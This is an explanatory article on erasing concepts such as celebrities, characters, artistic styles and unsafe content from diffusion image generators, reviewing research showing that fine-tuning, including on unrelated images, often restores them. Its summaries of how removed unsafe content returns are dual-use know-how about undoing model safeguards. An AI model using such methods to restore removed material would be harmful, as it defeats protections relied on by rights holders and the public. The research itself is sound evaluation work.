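# Can concepts erased from image generators be restored, and what does this mean for rights holders?

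## What it means to erase a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, without retraining it from scratch, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a fictional character, an artistic style, a person or a kind of object. The main methods date from 2023 onwards, after the release of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and change. Users found that it could produce passable imitations of a named illustrator's style, and several artists sued its makers. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the first remedies and claimed that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

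Researchers have since restored erased concepts in several ways. If a company has promised to remove someone's work, how much this should worry them depends on what erasure does inside the model and what counts as removal.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. In training, a computer takes a captioned picture, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network predict the noise. Write $x_0$ for the picture and $\epsilon$ for the noise. The noisy picture at step $t$ is then

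$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks as $t$ grows, until almost nothing but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture, the step and the caption $c$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the average squared error small:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\,\big].$$

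To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, then uses a decoder to turn the result into pixels. Such a model therefore represents a French horn as a tendency to remove noise in a way that produces a picture of one.

The prompt steers this process through the cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding $c_i$. Two matrices convert the embedding into a "key" $k_i=W_kc_i$ and a "value" $v_i=W_vc_i$, while each region of the half-finished picture supplies a "query" $q$. The match between query and key determines how much weight a word gets in that region, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. The words affect the picture only through $W_k$ and $W_v$.

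A second device, guidance, strengthens the prompt's influence. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big],\qquad \alpha>1 .$$

Some erasure methods rewrite the key and value matrices, through which the prompt influences the image. Others train the model to reverse the direction in which the prompt steers the image, so that a prompt naming the erased concept steers the image away from it.

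### Three things that go by the name of unlearning

In computer science, "unlearning" first meant removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, largely in response to data protection rules such as the European Union's right to be forgotten. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples, which requires a list of them.

A style or a kind of object may come from "a large and unknown subset of the training data", as Gandikota and colleagues observe, so concept erasure has no list of images to work from. A cartoon character, for example, appears in film stills, fan drawings and photographs of lunch boxes, often under captions that do not name it. Erasure therefore targets what the model produces when someone asks for the concept, and it can succeed without undoing the influence of any particular picture. Conversely, deleting one illustrator's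 files from the training data would not remove a style that hundreds of imitators had copied.

Filtering, which is often grouped with erasure, leaves the model unchanged. A filter blocks certain prompts, checks finished pictures, or steers generation away from a topic while the model runs. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter, but users could switch it off because the code was public. Filters work better when a company keeps the model on its own servers, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) concede in *MACE*, although they argue for erasure.

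The boundaries between these categories are not settled. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classes UCE, one of the best-known erasure methods, as a filter because it acts on how the model takes in the prompt. But UCE alters the model's weights, and users cannot switch it off by deleting a line of code, so it belongs with erasure. The loose vocabulary matters more to rights holders than the classification does, because a company that announces it has "unlearned" a character may mean any of the three.

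### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erasure turns an original model into an erased model. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, normally on a smaller set of images. ESD needs no images from outside at all, only the concept's name. The starting point is a wish about probabilities. If $\theta^*$ stands for the original parameters, the erased model should produce a picture $x$ with probability

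$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}} ,$$

so that a picture becomes rarer the more clearly the original model would recognise the concept $c$ in it. The number $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule, together with a standard link between probabilities and noise predictions, turns this wish into a target for the network:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big].$$

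This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The model in training, prompted with the concept's name, produces a partly denoised picture.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, with the name and without it.
3. The formula combines the two predictions into one that points away from the concept.
4. The training program adjusts the new model's parameters so that its own prediction for the name comes closer to that target.

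After 1,000 such training steps, each on one picture, the words "French horn" steer the model away from drawing French horns. The training uses the original model's knowledge of the concept to suppress it.

The effect of erasure depends heavily on which parameters the training can change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes only the other layers. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, it disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles were nearly unaffected. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from images in the style of other artists. The researchers' explanation is that the layers outside cross-attention contribute to how something looks, such as a car, whether or not the prompt names it.

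Stronger erasure also does more damage to the generator's other output. In a test on explicit images, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share removed from 83 to 92 per cent, but the loss of accuracy on ten unrelated kinds of object grew from 7 to 34 per cent. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same idea to autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. There too, stronger guidance erases more but reduces quality more.

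### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with training. Their method, UCE, computes new cross-attention matrices directly, in under a minute. The user draws up a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, and picks a neutral target $c_*$ for the first list; for an illustrator's name the target might be the word "art". The new matrix $W$ should treat each erased name as the old matrix treated the target, and should treat each preserved name as before:

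$$\min_W\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_*\|^2\;+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, the kind that fits a line through points. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one formula:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}W^{\text{old}}c_*c_i^{T}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

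The same calculation applies to both $W_k$ and $W_v$. The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together cover every direction of the embedding space, which short lists cannot do. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists and also protects other concepts.

After such an edit, prompting with an illustrator's name produces generic art, because the model now processes the name as if it were the word "art". Both this edit and ESD-x leave every layer outside cross-attention unchanged. They break the link between the word and the picture, but whatever the other layers contribute to the concept's appearance remains. This is a reason to suspect that the concept could return, but not yet evidence that it does.

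### MACE, SalUn and EraseDiff

The first of these methods relies on LoRA, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised in *LoRA* for adapting large language models. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition, $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. The layer then computes with $W_0+BA$. For GPT-3, this cut the file for one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People can share the addition separately from the model, and subtracting it gives back $W_0$ exactly.

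MACE, by Lu and colleagues, begins with a least-squares edit like UCE's. The edit targets the words around the concept's name, because those words pick up some of the concept's meaning and can evoke it without the name. MACE then trains one LoRA per concept to weaken the link between the name and the parts of the picture where the concept appears. Finally, it merges up to 100 of these LoRAs into the model with a second least-squares calculation.

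SalUn (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures how strongly each weight affects the model's error on images of the concept and marks the more influential half. It then fine-tunes only the marked weights so that the prediction for the concept's name matches the prediction for another concept. During fine-tuning, it also trains normally on the remaining images to preserve image quality.

*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes EraseDiff, which uses a similar mismatch between name and image. Other methods add an erasing term and a preserving term with a fixed weight between them, but EraseDiff treats erasure as a constraint. Each update must make the erasure more complete while staying as close as possible to the direction that preserves quality.

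*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups erasure methods by how they treat the concept's name. Some redirect the name to something else (UCE, MACE, SalUn), some push the model away from its old behaviour (ESD), and others suppress the internal signals that the name triggers. None of these methods finds the pictures that taught the model the concept and removes their effect.

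Nearly all tests of these five methods used early versions of Stable Diffusion or smaller models, and newer generators differ in design. *EraseAnything++* (2026) extends erasure to newer flow-based transformer models and to video. UCE can be applied to any design with the same kind of cross-attention matrices, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), whereas MACE does not work on autoregressive generators.

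### The retrained model as the standard

The natural way to judge an erased model is to compare it with one trained from the start without the material in question. Fan and colleagues treat such retraining as the gold standard and tested it on a small diffusion model that draws tiny pictures in ten classes. When retrained without aeroplanes, the model responded to the prompt "airplane" with unrelated pictures and drew cars, birds and horses no worse than before. Models treated with four simpler unlearning techniques either still produced aeroplanes or drew the other classes worse.

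They left this comparison out for Stable Diffusion because it required too much computation. Wu and colleagues put the training time for one version at about 150,000 GPU-hours. The standard is therefore mostly hypothetical for the generators that rights holders care about. Someone would also have to decide which of several billion pictures count as "the material in question".

Retraining also doesn't guarantee that a model will never produce the concept. The developers of Stable Diffusion filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 explicit pictures from it, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The filter may have missed some images, or the model may have assembled the concept from the remaining data, but the count doesn't show which.

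Because the retrained model is so rarely available, researchers often define success by output alone. Yuan and colleagues aim to keep the original model's range of pictures, minus those that show the concept. Cheng and colleagues aim for a model in whose pictures a perfect classifier would almost never find the concept. Both definitions concern only the pictures, so a model could meet either one with most of its old knowledge intact. Fan and colleagues accordingly class methods such as theirs as approximate unlearning, which carries no formal guarantee that the influence is gone.

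Restoration is any return of the ability to produce an erased concept, whatever the cause. The concept may return because the model kept some trace of it or because the model learned it again, and much of the later evidence depends on telling these apart. A handful of pictures is enough to teach a diffusion model a new subject, so a model that draws a character again after training on pictures of that character may have learned it from those pictures, whether or not any trace was left. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) avoid this ambiguity by leaving the erased concept out of their fine-tuning images. They call a return under those conditions resurgence. When the images do show the concept, only a comparison with a model that had never learned it can separate the two explanations.

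### How researchers score an erasure

The usual measure is a detector score, the share of generated images in which an automatic classifier finds the concept. To test ESD on objects, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images per class with the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name, and ran them through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The UCE experiments repeated the procedure. Some of the results, in per cent:

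| Erased class | Found before erasure | Found after ESD-u | Found after UCE | Other nine classes before | Other nine after ESD-u | Other nine after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 85.1 | 64.5 | 90.3 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
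| Average of ten classes | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

In the first row, the classifier found a cassette player in fewer than one image in six before any erasure, so a score near zero afterwards proves little. The French horn is a better test, but erasing it with ESD-u also badly damaged the other nine classes. The church mostly survived ESD-u. Gandikota and colleagues report that in the difficult cases their method removed only distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches and the ribs of parachutes, and left the larger object in place. A classifier that relies on such details could count a parachute as erased when a person would still see one.

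Other concepts need other detectors. For celebrities, Lu and colleagues used a face recogniser that identified the original model's portraits more than 99 per cent of the time. For the character Iron Man, Suriyakumar and colleagues asked a model that reads both images and text whether the character was in the picture and, separately, who was in it. They counted either a "yes" or the right name as a detection. Many studies also use CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture. Researchers can use it as a classifier, by taking the class name that fits best, or use the rating itself as a score.

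That last use is common for artistic styles and is the easiest to misread. A low rating for a prompt with an erased artist's name may mean that the style is gone, or that the model no longer draws anything that fits its prompt. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 artists at once, ESD-u had the lowest rating on the erased names, 19.7 against 29.6 for the original model, but it scored about as low, 19.6, on the names of 100 artists it was supposed to keep. MACE scored 22.6 on the erased names and 28.6 on the kept ones. The face recogniser's results could be misread in the same way. After many celebrities were erased with either form of ESD, a smaller share of the pictures contained any face, and a recogniser cannot identify a person without one.

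Lu and colleagues therefore combine three results in their object tests: how often the erased name still produces the object, how often its synonyms do, and how well the model still generates other classes. They use the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three results is poor. An edit that redirects one name may leave its synonyms working. After UCE had erased "automobile", CLIP recognised an automobile in 4.7 per cent of the images prompted with that word, but in 37.3 per cent of those prompted with synonyms.

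Style is especially difficult to assess because classifiers identify it poorly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UNLEARNCANVAS*, trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. It identified the correct style for 85.4 per cent of the collection's test images, but for only 56.7 per cent of images from a generator fine-tuned on the same collection. Part of this gap may be because the generator imitated the styles poorly. Their own benchmark avoids the problem by using 60 uniform, machine-made styles, for which accuracy on generated images reaches 98 per cent, but these styles differ somewhat from the work of actual painters.

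In the ESD study, 13 participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Genuine works by that artist averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and genuine works by a similar artist 3.16. After erasure with ESD-x, the average for the model's pictures fell to 1.12. The style was no longer recognizable, but the pictures also resembled the artist's work far less than the similar artist's work did. A model retrained without the artist's work but with the similar artist's might well score higher, in which case 1.12 reflects a model that avoids the style rather than one never trained on it.

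Claims that erasure leaves the rest of the model undamaged need similar care. Most methods protect a chosen set of other concepts during erasure, and most tests measure quality on that same set. Cheng and colleagues used SalUn to erase Van Gogh's style while retraining on 20 kinds of object to limit the damage. The model still got worse at styles outside that set, such as ink art, and at everyday scenes like a kitchen with a stove.

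Scores for a single method also vary between laboratories. ESD left a recognisable church in 54.2 per cent of images in its inventors' test but in 1.4 per cent in Fan and colleagues' test, though both used the same type of classifier and nearly the same prompt. For UCE, the difference is in image quality, measured by FID, the statistical distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better). With 100 artists erased, Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5, and a collapse in quality only at 500. Lu and colleagues found an FID of 77.7 with 100 erased. Gandikota and colleagues, who invented UCE, had set it to preserve the 900 other artists on their list, which probably explains much of the difference. A detector score therefore applies only to a particular erased model, with its settings, prompts and list of protected concepts. All the scores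 above come from models that nobody had changed since the erasure.

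## Fine-tuning on images that do not show the erased concept

People who download a model with open weights often fine-tune it, for instance to draw a particular face or to work in a particular style. Erasure therefore has to withstand further training by people who have no interest in the erased concept and may not know that it is missing. To test whether it does, Suriyakumar and colleagues erased a concept, fine-tuned the model on pictures of other things, and then prompted it for the erased concept.

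### One hundred celebrities and one superhero

The experiments, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, cover seven erasure methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff, SDD and Scissorhands. SDD trains the model to respond to the concept's name as if it had received no prompt. Scissorhands finds the weights most sensitive to the concept and concentrates its training on them.

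The researchers erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four separate tasks: 100 celebrities at once, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and a group of violent and abusive subjects. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on other material of the same kind. For the celebrity task, they used 25 pictures each of ten other celebrities. For Iron Man, they used nine other characters, including Gandalf, Luigi and SpongeBob, and for the objects, they used subjects such as trout, bees and roses. Fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps, usually with LoRA.

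These are the detector scores for five of the methods, where 0.950 means that the detector found the concept in 95 per cent of the images:

| Erasure method | Celebrities before fine-tuning | Celebrities after | Iron Man before fine-tuning | Iron Man after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 | 0.950 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| SDD | 0.556 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.367 |
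| MACE | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.100 | 0.267 |
| UCE | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Fine-tuning almost completely restored the celebrities that ESD had erased, despite its inventors' claim that nobody could circumvent the method. The result for SDD is less informative, because more than half of its portraits were still recognisable before fine-tuning. EraseDiff had apparently erased all 100 people, but fine-tuning restored most of them.

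The object scores were just as uneven. ESD's rose from 0.192 to 0.990 and SDD's from 0.000 to 0.355, while UCE's barely changed, from 0.023 to 0.030. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest resurgence after MACE in all four tasks, but MACE's object score fell slightly, from 0.045 to 0.033. UCE was also stable on the violent and abusive subjects, but this was of little use because the detector already found them in 65 per cent of the images before any fine-tuning, compared with 67 per cent afterwards.

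For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers report results only for ESD, SDD and UCE. The celebrities again returned after ESD (0.291 to 0.929) but not after UCE (0.002 to 0.004). Iron Man did not return after ESD, and after SDD the score rose from 0.000 to 0.167.

Iron Man came back much less than the faces did, and his scores are much less certain. MACE's score rose from 0.100 ± 0.100 to 0.267 ± 0.167, so the two ranges overlap. ESD scored 0.100 ± 0.067. Every Iron Man score is a multiple of one thirtieth, which would fit about thirty judgements per score. ESD's 0.100 would then represent three detections. These results give reason to suspect that the character can return, but they are too uncertain to rank the methods.

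These results also do not establish that fictional characters are safer than faces. In the celebrity models, 100 people had been erased, but only one character had been erased in the Iron Man models. The new portraits also closely resembled the erased material, whereas none of the nine characters used for fine-tuning is a superhero. The researchers wanted to erase more characters at once, but no method could do this without badly damaging the characters the model was supposed to keep. A studio that wants a whole cast removed would face this problem before it had to worry about resurgence.

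### How much fine-tuning it takes

Erased concepts can return after far fewer than 1,000 fine-tuning steps. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE, then varied the number of pictures and steps used in fine-tuning. The detector score reached 0.12 after 20 steps on 250 pictures, and 0.16 after 1,000 steps on 50 pictures. Resurgence increased with the number of both, and the researchers found no sign of a threshold below which fine-tuning was harmless.

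The researchers erased 1, 5, 10 or 100 celebrities, and 1, 3 or 5 kinds of object. With ESD, resurgence increased sharply as the number of erased concepts grew, but with the other six methods it did not depend noticeably on the number. A model is therefore more prone to resurgence if a company has used ESD to remove many names rather than one.

Fine-tuning with LoRA did not bring back any concepts erased with UCE, so the researchers ran a harder test in which they fine-tuned every weight in the network. They also tried fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers, the part that UCE edits. Across lists of 5, 10 and 100 celebrities, no score exceeded 0.004. The researchers call this a small degree of resurgence, but one of the erased models had already scored 0.004 before the fine-tuning, so the result is hard to distinguish from no resurgence.

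The location of the edit cannot fully explain why some erasures last. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the cross-attention layers mattered most for ESD. Erasing there reduced resurgence, and erasing in the whole network added only a little more protection. But ESD changed only the cross-attention layers in the main tests, and the celebrities still returned almost completely. The researchers suspect that UCE is stable because it redirects a name straight to a broader term, such as "a celebrity", in one calculation. They also analysed a simplified linear model, in which any overlap between the new training and the erased concept is enough to cause some resurgence.

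### Erased objects in pictures of something else

Someone who fine-tunes a model after a concept has been erased could get images of that concept without asking for it. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased automobiles with MACE and then fine-tuned the model, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced an automobile.

The researchers ran 2,000 prompts for objects that the model was supposed to keep, and counted the images in which an erased object appeared after fine-tuning but had not appeared before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 images, for SDD with five erased objects. MACE's rates were 0.3% and 0.4%, depending on the number of erased objects, and UCE's highest was just under 0.4%. EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands produced no such images.

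At rates this low, misreadings by the classifier could account for some of the cases. After ESD, erased objects came back almost every time someone asked for them by name, but almost never appeared under other prompts (a rate of 0.0002 at most). After MACE, they did not come back when asked for by name, but appeared a few times under other prompts. A company that checks an updated model only by prompting it with the erased names would miss those appearances.

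### From golf clubs to piano keyboards

Other celebrities are conceptually close to an erased celebrity. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) used training material that ranged from closely to distantly related to the erased concept. For each concept, they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o list ten others, from most to least closely related. The list for golf balls was golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges, miniature golf, tennis balls, baseball gloves, soccer balls, frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards.

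Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a later model than the one under test, then generated 50 pictures for each item. A picture of a golf tee can easily include a golf ball, so the researchers kept the erased concept out by having GPT-4o write prompts that did not mention it, instructing the generator to avoid it, and discarding any picture in which a classifier still found it. Finally, they fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the ten sets in order, making eight passes through each.

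They measured stability in two ways. The first, the "revival point", is the number of sets after which the erased concept counts as restored, meaning that the CLIP rating is within 0.02 of the original model's and a classifier finds the concept in at least 30 per cent of 100 test images. For the second, they started afresh from the erased model for each related concept and counted how many passes through that one set it took to reach the CLIP threshold. They stopped after 91 passes if the erased concept had not returned.

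The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives scores for ten erased concepts. The table shows the classifier's results for three of them, all of which it had found in at least 98 per cent of the original model's images:

| Erased concept | Method | Before fine-tuning | After four sets | After ten sets | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 4 |
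| Golf ball | SalUn | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 3 |
| Golf ball | MACE | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | none |
| Golf ball | UCE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | none |
| Pikachu | ESD | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 8 |
| Pikachu | MACE | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.24 | none |
| Pikachu | UCE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | none |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD-u | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 5 |
| Van Gogh's style | EraseDiff | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Van Gogh's style | SalUn | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1 |
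| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

A revival point of 0 means that the concept passed both thresholds before any fine-tuning, so UCE had never properly erased Van Gogh's style. It did no better with Picasso's style, which the classifier still detected in about half of the images. UCE's good results in this test were for things with a definite name and shape.

A concept can partly return even when the result is "none". After erasure with MACE and fine-tuning on all ten sets, the classifier found Pikachu in 24 of 100 images, compared with 3 before fine-tuning. That is below the threshold, but Pikachu's owners would probably not consider the character removed.

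The supplement also allows a comparison between faces and characters, because George and colleagues erased one concept at a time. After erasure with ESD and fine-tuning on all ten sets, three celebrities scored between 0.52 and 0.55, and Pikachu scored 0.39. This gap is much narrower than the one Suriyakumar and colleagues found, between 0.950 and 0.100, which suggests that their gap was partly due to the number of celebrities they erased. Ordinary things can return more readily than faces or characters. After erasure with ESD, fine-tuning raised the score for dogs from 0.18 to 1.00, with a revival point of 2.

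George and colleagues conclude that erased concepts revive even after fine-tuning on unrelated material. The sequence only partly supports this. With ESD-u, the golf ball passed the thresholds after four fine-tuning sets, all about golf. Because golf balls had returned well before the training reached piano keyboards, the sequence cannot show whether piano keyboards alone would have restored them.

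Another group repeated the test while developing a defence. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, again used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with golf balls and Van Gogh's style as the erased concepts and the same thresholds. They tried four methods on each concept:

| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | returned | returned |
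| ESD-x | returned | did not return |
| UCE | never erased | did not return |
| Receler | did not return | did not return |

Receler, which inserts small trained modules into the network, also held in the tests of George and colleagues, although their classifier still found dogs in 22 of 100 images after fine-tuning on all ten sets. Of the erasures that had worked, ESD-u's were the easiest to undo. Aladawi and colleagues report that 50 training images were enough to bring back golf balls erased with ESD-u, and that the score later peaked at 0.75. ESD-x resisted restoration better than ESD-u on both concepts, which fits the finding that erasure in the cross-attention layers is harder to undo.

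George and colleagues found that UCE erased golf balls but not Van Gogh's style. Aladawi and colleagues found the reverse, with the style remaining in 11 per cent of images and golf balls in 80 per cent. They suspect that the results differ because of settings and the way the software encodes the prompt. Whatever the cause, a company cannot use UCE's stability in published tests as evidence about its own model. It would have to show that its own edit erased the concept, then fine-tune the edited model and check whether the concept returns.

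### Training on everything except the erased class

The experiments so far imitate an ordinary user. Yuan and colleagues consider someone who wants to undo an erasure but does not know which concept was erased. This person has the model's weights, knows what prompts for it look like, and collects pictures similar to those the model was still meant to produce after the erasure. The procedure, called DiMRA, continues ordinary training on these pictures, none of which shows the erased concept.

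The cleanest version of the test uses a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs in ten classes. Yuan and colleagues erased one class, checked that a classifier detected it in none of 1,000 images, and then trained the model for 60,000 steps on the other nine classes. They ran this training once with the photographs the erasure method had used to protect those nine classes and once with photographs the model had never seen.

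The researchers erased each of five classes in turn. After 10,000 steps of erasure with SalUn, training on the familiar photographs restored the erased class, with peak scores from 0.647 for aeroplanes to 0.916 for cats. With the unseen photographs, the peaks ranged from 0.277 for aeroplanes to 0.718 for deer. When the researchers erased for twice as long, the peak with unseen photographs fell to 0.042 for aeroplanes but was still 0.691 for cats. These peaks are the highest scores at any point during training, so they measure how far the concept could return, not how often a user would encounter it.

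A second method, which erases the unwanted class by increasing the model's error on pictures of it, did far worse. It damaged the generator so badly that its other pictures became hard to recognise. Yet after the shorter erasure, the erased class returned with a score above 0.9 in every case, so damage to a model is evidently not a sign that the concept is gone.

For Van Gogh's style, Yuan and colleagues turned to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the machine-made styles of UnlearnCanvas. They had the original model generate new pictures in all the other styles, nearly 20,000 of them, and trained the erased models on these for up to 10,000 steps. Before this training, no erased model had scored above 0.02. The highest scores during it depended on how long the erasure had lasted:

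| Method | 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 erasure steps | 5,000 erasure steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| EraseDiff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Scissorhands | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Concept Ablation replaces the erased concept with a broader one, much like UCE, but does so through training. Another 400 steps of training were enough to restore Van Gogh's style in models that had been erased with Concept Ablation, EraseDiff or ESD. A picture counted as a Van Gogh if his style was among the classifier's three best guesses. This inflates the scores somewhat, but the scores before the further training were close to zero under the same rule.

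Longer erasure training made SalUn and Scissorhands considerably more resistant to resurgence but made almost no difference to the other methods. Yuan and colleagues attribute the resurgence to erasure training that does not converge and so leaves the weights close to the original ones, and they based their defence, DiMUM, on this explanation. They also warn against relying on ever longer erasure for protection. The model had learned the UnlearnCanvas styles in only 20,000 steps, and the more steps an erasure needs, the less it saves compared with retraining.

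Restoration may have been easier in the Van Gogh test because the original model generated all the training pictures, and training one model on another's output tends to make the first behave like the second. The CIFAR-10 test does not have this weakness because it used real photographs, and the erased class still came back.

### What the model must have kept

Training a model on pictures of ten actors cannot teach it what an eleventh looks like. If the eleventh actor's name produces the right face after such training, the information must have been in the model all along. Resurgence is therefore stronger evidence that information survived erasure than restoration with new pictures of the concept, since those pictures could supply the information themselves. At least for ESD and EraseDiff, the celebrity scores show that erasure suppressed the faces but left much of the information about them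 in the model.

The fine-tuning may have worked partly by repairing general damage, such as the loss of faces of any kind after ESD. But restoring the general ability to draw faces would only let the model draw a face, and an image counted as a success only if it showed the right one.

The inference is weaker for styles. The image sets that George and colleagues used against the erasure of Van Gogh included Impressionism, Neo-Impressionism, Expressionism and one called "Vivid and Expressive Landscape". Their test prompts named the painter and also mentioned swirling clouds and starry skies. With that training and those prompts, a model that had never been trained on a Van Gogh might produce something that a classifier takes for one. The same doubt applies in a small way to Iron Man, since a model trained on other armoured heroes might occasionally produce one that passes for him.

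Fine-tuning a retrained model in the same way and checking what it produces would remove this doubt. Retraining Stable Diffusion costs too much. Retraining the small CIFAR-10 generator would have been affordable, but Yuan and colleagues compared only erased models with each other.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in image classifiers, which label pictures instead of making them. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, they removed the influence of particular training examples, and accuracy on those examples fell to about 50 per cent. After further training on the remaining examples alone, it climbed back to nearly 100 per cent. So the effect does not depend on prompts or on anything peculiar to diffusion models. However, their experiments concern single examples, whereas a rights holder usually wants a whole character or style removed.

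It is less certain how unrelated the new images can be and still restore the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their images as "seemingly unrelated", but they used images of other celebrities to restore erased celebrities, and images of other characters to restore an erased character. Yuan and colleagues used every other style in the collection, with prompts that differed from the Van Gogh prompts only in the style's name. Nobody in these studies erased Iron Man and then fine-tuned the model on photographs of shoes, which is closer to what a shop would do.

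The best evidence for a wider effect comes from work on unsafe content. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took models from which leading methods had removed such content and fine-tuned them only on harmless images. The models then produced unsafe content almost as readily as before erasure. Unsafe content is a much broader category than a single character, however, and may be easier to restore.

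### Newer generators

All the experiments above with characters, styles and objects used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, or a smaller model. Repeating them on later generators is difficult because many erasure methods do not work well there, and a concept has to be erased before anyone can test whether it resurges.

Stable Diffusion XL uses two text encoders to process each prompt. According to *Forget-It-All* (2026), most openly available erasure methods either do not support that design or perform very badly on it. UCE was the only existing method the paper treated as reliable enough for a comparison, and it still left the erased concepts recognisable in 12.6 per cent of images on average. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports a similar decline in performance on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version that makes a picture in one to four steps instead of several dozen. It gives ESD as an example of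 a method that loses much of its effect.

FLUX, a more recent family of models, uses a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion's network, along with a different training procedure and text encoder. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that researchers had no systematic benchmark for the robustness of erasure on such models. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) tests restoration on FLUX.1-dev, but with training aimed at the erased concept, so it does not show whether a customer's unrelated fine-tuning would have the same effect.

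## Fine-tuning and edits meant to restore the concept

An erased character can return as a side effect of other training. People can also restore it deliberately, by fine-tuning the model to generate it or by editing the model's weights directly. These attempts often succeed, but many of them add outside information about the concept, and success in those cases does not show that the erased model had kept any information about it.

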